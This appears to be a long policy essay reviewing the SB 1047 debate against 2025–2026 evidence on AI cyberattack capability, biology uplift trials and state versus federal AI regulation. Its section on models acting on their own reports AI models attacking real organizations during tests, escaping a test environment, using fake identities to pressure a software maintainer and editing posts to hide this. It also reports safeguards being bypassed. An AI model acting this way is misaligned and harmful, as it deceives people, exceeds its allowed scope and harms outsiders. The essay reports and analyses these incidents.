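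The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a fifteen-hour attack gives a security team time to notice it. Results from Irregular, an AI security firm, support this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not breach fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, though the two organizations tested different targets.

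How far does it matter that the safeguards were off? People who use Astra through OpenAI do face them. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have a

1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 51 percent

chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts, so this is only a rough guide to how much protection a high refusal rate gives.

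Neither protection lasts once a model's weights are public. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were performing about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities starting sometime between about March and June 2027.

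There is less evidence about attacks on critical infrastructure, which SB 1047 was concerned with, than about attacks on office networks. The Decoder reported that a version of Claude Mythos had solved Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

This evidence refutes the claim that AI-run cyberattacks are fiction. It also weakens the narrower objection from 2024 that nobody had shown a model would make an attack much easier. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but a model that needs no help and costs $168 a run has lowered the skill required. The result is also hard to reconcile with the eight groups' claim that language models can't acquire new skills. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and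 built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A defender of the claim could say that the models were only combining skills from their training, but that would not make an attack less harmful.

None of this evidence shows that a $500 million attack on infrastructure is likely. The likelihood depends on who wants to carry one out, how well the target is defended, and whether defenders use the same models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

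### Biological weapons

The skeptics have better evidence on biology than they had in 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction on tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is used in gene therapy and is not dangerous.

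The trial mainly measured how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), so the trial detected no benefit from chatbots. The Fortune article's "marginal risk" test requires this comparison, which measures what chatbots add to what people can already find online.

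But the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them, but far fewer people succeeded, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide. It ranges from the chatbot group being about a quarter as successful as the group without chatbots to being 2.6 times as successful. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

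Other measures suggest modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

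A multiplier of that size matters a great deal if the original risk is high and very little if it is low. Take the invented law from earlier, with its yearly cost of $50 million and its one-in-ten chance of preventing a $10 trillion pandemic. Suppose, generously, that the trial's multiplier also applies to the chance of such a pandemic. If b is the yearly chance without AI, the law breaks even on the added risk when

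0.1 × 0.42 × b × $10 trillion = $50 million,

which makes b about 1 in 8,400. Someone who thinks novices are much less likely than that to cause a pandemic could oppose the law without denying that chatbots help.

The trial also gives reason to doubt the forecasters. Beforehand, biologists and people with good forecasting records expected 27 percent of the chatbot group to finish, and 12 percent of the others. They overestimated both groups and predicted a large benefit from the chatbot that did not appear. Much of the case for SB 1047 rested on expert forecasts of this kind, such as Kevin Esvelt's about new pathogens.

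Participants struggled partly because the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because video is better for learning what healthy cells look like. The trial was easier than reality in one respect, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to acquire materials. But it understates the danger in other respects. It tested novices, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and catch a model's mistakes. Its models were also well over a year old by the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. The trial provides no evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which SB 1047 also covered.

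Some people have at least tried to misuse AI in this way. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) lists the summer's safety news, including a report from Anthropic that people had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards to attempt, and often carry out, harmful activities from misinformation to cyberattacks and the development of bioweapons. He does not specify which attempts succeeded, so his summary is evidence that such users exist, but not that a model has given any of them a working weapon.

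There is also new evidence on a concern about fine-tuning that Assembly staff raised in 2024. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. The method worked, but fine-tuning might undo its effect.

### Models acting on their own

The third harm on SB 1047's list, serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight, attracted the most ridicule. Dean Ball called it science fiction, and Jay Obernolte had assured readers that AI systems can only do what people tell them.

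At the end of July 2026, AI models in a hacking exercise at AISI acted against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

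In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

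AISI had made the behavior easier. It had left internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise seem unsolvable by legitimate means, but the model sometimes behaved this way even when its instructions were correct.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 had thought it was all part of a game. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So innocent confusion is at best a partial excuse. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and in September AISI reported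 that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real companies or organizations during tests. In mitigation, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because the search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no chance to attack anyone.

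According to Millar, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in that attack. Millar also reports that Google announced in September that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May.

These incidents refute Obernolte's reassurance in the sense his argument depended on. AISI asked Mythos 5 to solve an exercise and never told it to deceive anyone. The institute wrote that this kind of deception had, until recently, "been largely theoretical". The eight groups had used nearly the same phrase for all the harms SB 1047 addressed. A person who did the same things might well have committed a crime, so Ball's remark about science fiction also looks worse in hindsight.

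His later argument, that an AI seeking power would prefer business to violence, has held up better. Nothing here contradicts it, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task, not seeking power. But a model can also do serious damage while trying to finish a task.

It is less clear that the bill would have helped. Its ban on using dangerous models had an exception for testing, and the AISI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. The duties to secure a model, be able to shut it down and report incidents were more relevant. James Broughel's doubts about safety assessments also look stronger than they did in 2024, because the problems arose during assessments and a model that gives false reasons for its actions is harder to assess.

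### Whether anything has reached the bill's threshold

AISI's incident fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Millar gives no death toll or damage figure for the incidents on his list, so the list is not evidence that any of them reached either threshold.

Such an event could still have occurred undetected. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, even though it had the transcripts. The victim of an expensive cyberattack would often find it even harder to tell whether the attacker had used a model.

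Suppose, though, that there has been no catastrophe. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so the calculation used earlier for the record in 2024 now gives an upper limit of

3 / 4 = 0.75 disasters a year,

down from 1.7. A clean record would still be compatible with one disaster every sixteen months. The eight groups' most careful claim, that nobody had misused AI to cause mass casualties, may well still be true, but it carries only a little more weight than it did in 2024.

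### Petti's case against the safety movement

Matthew Petti made a different argument in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, which Reason published on 22 September 2026. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over fears that its product could destroy humanity, and the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had publicly estimated a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. Petti argued that the most dramatic warnings were coming from inside the companies because the people building AI and the people who fear it share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity.

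In his view, this belief is harmful because it leads would-be regulators, including industry leaders, to push for keeping AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He also argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of knowledge about AI and of tools to defend against its harmful uses, and that the belief produces odd design choices that make AI harder to control. As an example of where this belief leads, he cited AI 2027, a pair of scenarios by AI safety researchers in which even the happy ending has the US government consolidating all the AI labs under presidential control.

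Petti treated harmful uses of AI as something people need to defend against, whereas Steven Greenhut had treated them as fiction. Petti reserved his doubts for superintelligence. He questioned whether AI can outdo people at every kind of task or will stay "jagged", brilliant in some areas and poor in others, and whether AI that improves itself will set off an explosion of intelligence. He also questioned whether something can be smarter than humans and still pursue arbitrary, destructive goals, and whether being smarter would be enough to overcome human will and economic forces.

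These are fair questions about extinction, but the harms listed in SB 1047 don't depend on the answers. A model with uneven abilities is still dangerous if it is good at breaking into networks.

The year's events give some support to Petti's worry about secrecy. AISI could switch off the models' filters because the companies treat it as a trusted partner. Most independent researchers don't have that access, so they can't repeat its tests. Anthropic searched its own transcripts, partly with its own model. But secrecy is a reason to require more disclosure, and SB 1047 would have required published safety plans and audit reports. Petti's case is much stronger against a ban on independent research or a merger of the labs than against a bill like SB 1047.

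Three weeks later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered the cruder theory that companies talk about extinction to boost their stock or get smaller rivals banned. He pointed out that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

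This survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere and extends well beyond the companies. Because it measures opinion, it is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, particularly after forecasters did so badly on the biology trial. It also doesn't answer Petti, who already thinks the believers are sincere but objects to the effects of their policies, which could include a monopoly.

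## State or federal rules: the veto, the moratorium and the lighter laws

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it covered too little, whereas the columnists had attacked it for covering too much. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

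Greenhut welcomed the veto message anyway. He liked Newsom's reminder that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and thought the governor "seemed to recognize" that rules should address demonstrable harms. Newsom accepted several of the columnists' arguments, but not those that would have ruled out any state law on catastrophic risk.

| Columnists' argument | Newsom's position |
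|---|---|
| The bill would hold back innovation | Agreed |
| The law should look at uses, not the size of a model | Mostly agreed |
| Rules need evidence behind them | Agreed, and wanted "empirical evidence and science" |
| The bill reached too far | Said that it missed dangerous smaller models |
| Catastrophe is far-fetched | Disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve" |
| Safety from such models is a federal job | Thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing |

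In early 2026 Greenhut praised Newsom's veto message again and quoted its paragraph on adaptability in full. He left out the next paragraph, in which Newsom agrees with Wiener that the state can't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Someone who read only the column would think Greenhut and Newsom agreed more than they did.

Mowshowitz didn't believe that Newsom sincerely objected to the bill's narrow coverage. Weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and a bill that also covered small models would surely have had a larger one. Mowshowitz thought lobbying, fear for the industry and presidential ambition were more likely motives. Nobody can check a motive, but narrow coverage can hardly have been the decisive objection, because the law Newsom signed a year later also starts at 10^26 operations and exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

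Mowshowitz also warned opponents of the bill that they might regret asking for rules on uses of AI, because California would write a long and growing list of them. He credited Dean Ball with seeing the same danger. Ball cited an order from Newsom that already required prospective state contractors to document every use of generative AI. The warning came partly true for Greenhut, who spent much of autumn 2025 attacking AB 1064, a bill about one such use, chatbots that act as companions to children.

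### The "Sacramento Effect"

Greenhut also complained that SB 1047 would have become the national standard. In 2024, Reason called this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", by which companies around the world end up following European rules. California's privacy law, for example, protects residents even when they are outside the state. Many companies find it easier to treat every customer as a Californian than to run two systems. The effect is stronger for AI models because a company trains a large model once for everybody, whereas it can keep its self-driving cars out of a state whose rules it dislikes.

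The columnists often paired this with a second complaint, that 50 states would produce a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. The two complaints are hard to reconcile. If every company follows California, companies face one rule, perhaps a bad one, rather than 50. A patchwork does serious damage only where obeying the strictest state fails to satisfy the others. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents and California gives them 15 days, so a company that reports to both within 72 hours meets both deadlines, with some extra paperwork. The rules would truly conflict only if one state forbade what another required. In *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, a column from spring 2026, Greenhut asks how companies can comply when states "might approve conflicting measures", but gives no example from the frontier laws.

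The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) predicted that other states would copy the idea of SB 53 but differ in the details. New York's March 2026 amendment instead brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, though some differences remain, so the prediction wasn't entirely wrong.

The number of bills also exaggerates the problem. Several columns cited 1,000 or more state AI bills. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) put the 2025 total at 1,208, of which 145, or about one in eight, became law.

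### Why dangerous models might be a federal matter

In *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, the AEI version of his September column, Rinehart (2024) argued that if these models are as dangerous as some people claim, they should be "the purview of the federal government". This uses the supporters' warnings against the bill, since greater danger would weaken California's claim to handle it, but Rinehart gave the point only one sentence.

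The full case had appeared in June 2024, when Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, offered three reasons:

1. California might be unable to hire the experts it needed, with a $60 billion budget deficit and state pay scales, and its legislators could not see classified intelligence.
2. Different state rules could slow a technology that companies build for a national market, and early mistakes would be hard to undo.
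3. Californians might want a different balance of risk and benefit from other Americans, most of whom have no vote in California.

They considered the third the most fundamental. They were also unusually fair to the other side, writing that anyone convinced of a substantial near-term risk of catastrophe should think laws like SB 1047 "a good bet". They argued that a state should not decide the question, without claiming that the "doomers" were wrong.

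About 12 percent of Americans live in California, so the complaint about representation is serious. But California wouldn't necessarily regulate too much. The state gets a large share of the industry's jobs and taxes, while most victims of an engineered pandemic would live elsewhere, so a legislature that cared only about Californians would have a reason to regulate AI too little. Greenhut himself gave evidence of this when he wrote that the state's tax system relies on the success of its AI companies and that Newsom knew it. The mismatch is a good argument for a federal minimum standard, but a weaker one for Congress stopping a state from going further.

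Ball and Rozenshtein compared AI models to electrical outlets, which don't vary from state to state because they follow a national standard. But their proposal would have barred states from regulating models even if Congress wrote no rules of its own, and they suspected that Congress had stayed out deliberately. A bipartisan Senate group had just recommended $32 billion for AI research, but only a study of when testing before release might be needed. Ball and Rozenshtein did "not necessarily oppose" federal laws of this kind, but they didn't ask for one.

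Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* that he would wait to regulate until the potential for catastrophe was clearer, which he said might happen soon. He expected the evidence to lead Washington to act. Meanwhile, he helped draft a bill that would have stopped the states from passing such rules. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced it as a ban on state laws like SB 1047.

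Supporters of state laws reply that a state can act now and give way to federal law later. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 allowed for federal pre-emption. The Center for Data Innovation acknowledged that California officials presented SB 53 as a bridge until Congress acted.

### The lighter laws as a test

Reactions to SB 53 and the RAISE Act could show which objections to SB 1047 had mattered to its critics. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July that both bills departed from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers. SB 53 also had no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Writers who had opposed SB 1047 because of these provisions should have objected less to SB 53, though those who opposed any state regulation of models could oppose both bills without contradiction.

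Adam Thierer belongs in the second group. In August 2025 he and the law professor Kevin Frazier wrote R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, which criticized SB 53 and other California bills for micromanaging technology "based on hypothetical future problems". They didn't say why catastrophic harm was still hypothetical. They also complained that nobody knew who counted as a "large developer". The final law settled this by setting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

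Their evidence on cost concerned much smaller firms than those SB 53 covers. They wrote that changing a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a typical start-up has about $55,000 a month to spend. That is a fair point about AI bills in general, but SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that much computing costs $100 million, it equals about 150 years of the start-up's budget.

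Later that year, Frazier and Thierer's newsletter article *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* argued for pre-emption without mentioning SB 53 or catastrophic risk. Its main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which, according to one analysis, would leave the state with 30,000 fewer jobs. The law's economic costs are no reason to support or oppose a rule about weapons and cyberattacks.

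Greenhut's criticism softened a little. In the R Street Institute's copy of his autumn column, he called most of California's new AI laws "manageable for the industry". The column's specific objections to SB 53 came from ChatGPT, which Greenhut said in the third paragraph had largely written the first two. He added that he couldn't take issue with its summary. In early 2026 he described SB 53 as less restrictive than SB 1047 "but less than ideal".

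He did not soften his view of the danger. In November 2025, in The American Spectator, he quoted a draft executive order that described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. He called the passage "a correct read on what's going on" and then turned to the number of bills.

Around the same time, another conservative magazine, the Claremont Institute's The American Mind, also opposed state rules, but it treated the danger as real. *We Shouldn't Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* cited a Chinese-run cyberattack that had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 companies, and took it as proof that frontier AI is part of the country's national security infrastructure. The article called SB 53 "much tamer than it could have been" but objected in principle to one state holding such power. Opponents of state rules could therefore argue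 either that the threat was imaginary or that it was too serious to leave to California. These arguments contradict each other, and only the second gives Congress a reason to act.

Two of these pieces also misdescribed the law, which creates no approval step. The American Mind's writer thought California had to approve a company's safety plan. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* said SB 53 lets state agencies "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe".

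The most specific criticism of the RAISE Act came from Will Rinehart. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* (September 2025), he said the bill favored "checking boxes over achieving actual beneficial outcomes". He considered its reasonableness standards, five-year record-keeping, safety protocols and audits redundant and potentially contradictory. The worry about box-checking is sensible because a company can keep perfect records of a useless test. But Rinehart had also objected that SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which is about outcomes, was too vague. If he objects to both outcome standards and required procedures, it is hard to see what kind of safety law he would accept. The same article quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who compared state policy to a laboratory experiment that stops being one "once the fumes escape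 the hood". Nobody in the article argued about whether catastrophe was likely.

The Wall Street Journal is behind a paywall, so its columnists' views of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the moratorium remain uncertain. Its news reporting did contribute to the debate; Michael Strain, for example, used it in 2026.

### The moratorium and the conservatives who opposed it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Many members seem not to have noticed the provision. RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she would have voted against the package if she had known about it. The Republican senators Josh Hawley, co-author of the 2023 licensing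 framework, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also opposed the provision.

The moratorium's supporters included most of the institutions whose writers had fought SB 1047. The Reason Foundation argued that a moratorium on state rules for the design and performance of models was consistent with federalism. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* argued to Republicans who cared about states' rights that a vote against the moratorium was a vote "to empower Sacramento at the expense of Nashville". It noted that these Republicans had recently voted to overturn California's stricter rules on car emissions.

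Conservative opponents of the moratorium mostly cared about children and the power of large technology companies. In a Daily Signal column, *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, Tutor (2025) argued that the moratorium would paralyze state laws against abuses such as deepfake images of child sexual abuse. A Fox News op-ed criticized California's rules but also cited a letter against the moratorium signed by 40 attorneys general from both parties. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, later called barring state regulation a "subsidy to Big Tech".

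Blackburn negotiated a shorter, five-year version of the moratorium and then abandoned it. According to the Center for American Progress, she said it could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" until Congress passed protections of its own. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. R Street later wrote in its op-ed on Newsom that the attempt had "narrowly failed".

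Senators overwhelmingly rejected a broad moratorium, but they did not endorse laws like SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes senators who were reluctant to undercut state work on privacy and voice cloning. Few of the objections concerned frontier models. A year earlier, Ball and Rozenshtein had proposed a narrower version that would have left states free to regulate most uses of AI. Senators never voted on it, and it might have lost fewer conservatives.

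### From a moratorium to a federal framework

Thierer (2025) put a narrower plan to a House subcommittee that autumn in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He asked Congress to pre-empt state rules on frontier models and laboratories but leave states their general laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety of frontier models instead, he said, and Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. Congress could also consider "light-touch" federal rules, perhaps including transparency requirements or tailored liability.

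This is the clearest federal alternative that any of the main free-market writers offered. It also shows that much of his objection to SB 53 was about who had written it, since most of the bill consists of transparency requirements. But he was firmer about preemption than about safety rules. He wrote that Congress "should expressly preempt" the states, but only that it "can" or "could" adopt the safety rules. If Congress had enacted only the preemption, nobody would have been legally required to publish a safety framework.

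On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). It set up a task force to challenge them in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those that conflicted with federal policy. Some conservatives were uneasy, as the title of The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* suggests. A legislative framework followed in March 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* found that five of its seven parts called for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud. The framework's deregulatory core concerned frontier AI development, the one area where SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply.

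Greenhut called the framework "mostly on point". Michael Strain, an economist at AEI, went further in National Review's *Trump Is Correct*, published on 27 April. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House was lobbying against AI bills in at least six Republican-led states, and some of those bills would have imposed transparency or safety rules on model developers. Strain wrote that the White House was "absolutely doing the right thing", because AI was the strongest potential source of long-term prosperity and a patchwork of state laws could slow it. He proposed no federal safety law. He quoted the December order's promise of a national framework, but the order's list of what that framework should protect covers children, speech, copyright and communities, not catastrophic risk. The bills in Republican-led states also weaken the idea that these laws are a blue-state project.

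### Whether they backed a federal safety law

That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at breaking into computers, and the administration changed course. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that officials were reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had once mocked. This was awkward for anyone who had said that the federal government should be the one to deal with dangerous models.

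Some writers on the right supported closer scrutiny of frontier models. Townhall's *The Real AI Risk Isn't Regulation, It's Strategic Blindness* (2026) supported a targeted federal review of these models as "basic national defense", and criticized people who hear "oversight" and imagine a government takeover. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who had both earlier supported pre-emption, argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) that American dominance would depend on better ways to test and secure frontier models.

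Others opposed federal review with arguments already used in 2024. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* said that certification would offer "at most a false sense of security", Newsom's phrase from the veto, and that big companies could bear the cost more easily than start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* warned that even a voluntary 90-day review would come to be expected and would let rivals catch up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* said pre-emption was "only half the job" and that the other half was firm limits on federal power.

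These are different people from Rinehart and Thierer, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone was hypocritical. Opposing a review before release is also compatible with supporting a lighter federal law. But the contrast does suggest that some of the allies who wanted to take AI regulation away from the states did not want much federal regulation either.

By June Congress had a draft that offered both halves of Thierer's bargain. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, identifies it as the Great American AI Act, from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, whose line about robots Greenhut had quoted against SB 1047. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Bullock supports safety rules and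 objected to the extent of the pre-emption, whereas the Competitive Enterprise Institute had opposed giving the federal government the power.

In September 2026 two politicians on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the boldest federal proposal, a bill to ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason on 19 November, objected that it would ban systems for their capabilities rather than for harm they had caused. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same argument, but his criticism of the drafting is stronger. The bill bans any system with a "precursor" trait, and one such trait is the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can do this, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. It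 would also punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

SB 1047 did not have this problem, because it allowed any model whose developer took reasonable care. Schlangen's argument is against a ban, so it doesn't show what he would think of a federal version of SB 53.

| Writer | View of state frontier rules | Federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024 | Pre-empt | Not necessarily opposed |
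| Rinehart, 2024 | A federal matter if the danger is real | Preferred voluntary testing agreements |
| Thierer, 2025 | Pre-empt | Oversight by NIST; perhaps transparency or liability rules |
| Greenhut, 2025 | Leave to Congress | Only "if there's a need" |
| Strain, April 2026 | Supported lobbying against them | None proposed |
| Townhall, May 2026 | Critical of rules for ordinary AI tools | Supported targeted review |

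Congress was divided. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted AI labs to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate legislation. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, saw room for compromise. Any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, so Congress might settle on rules that address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation".
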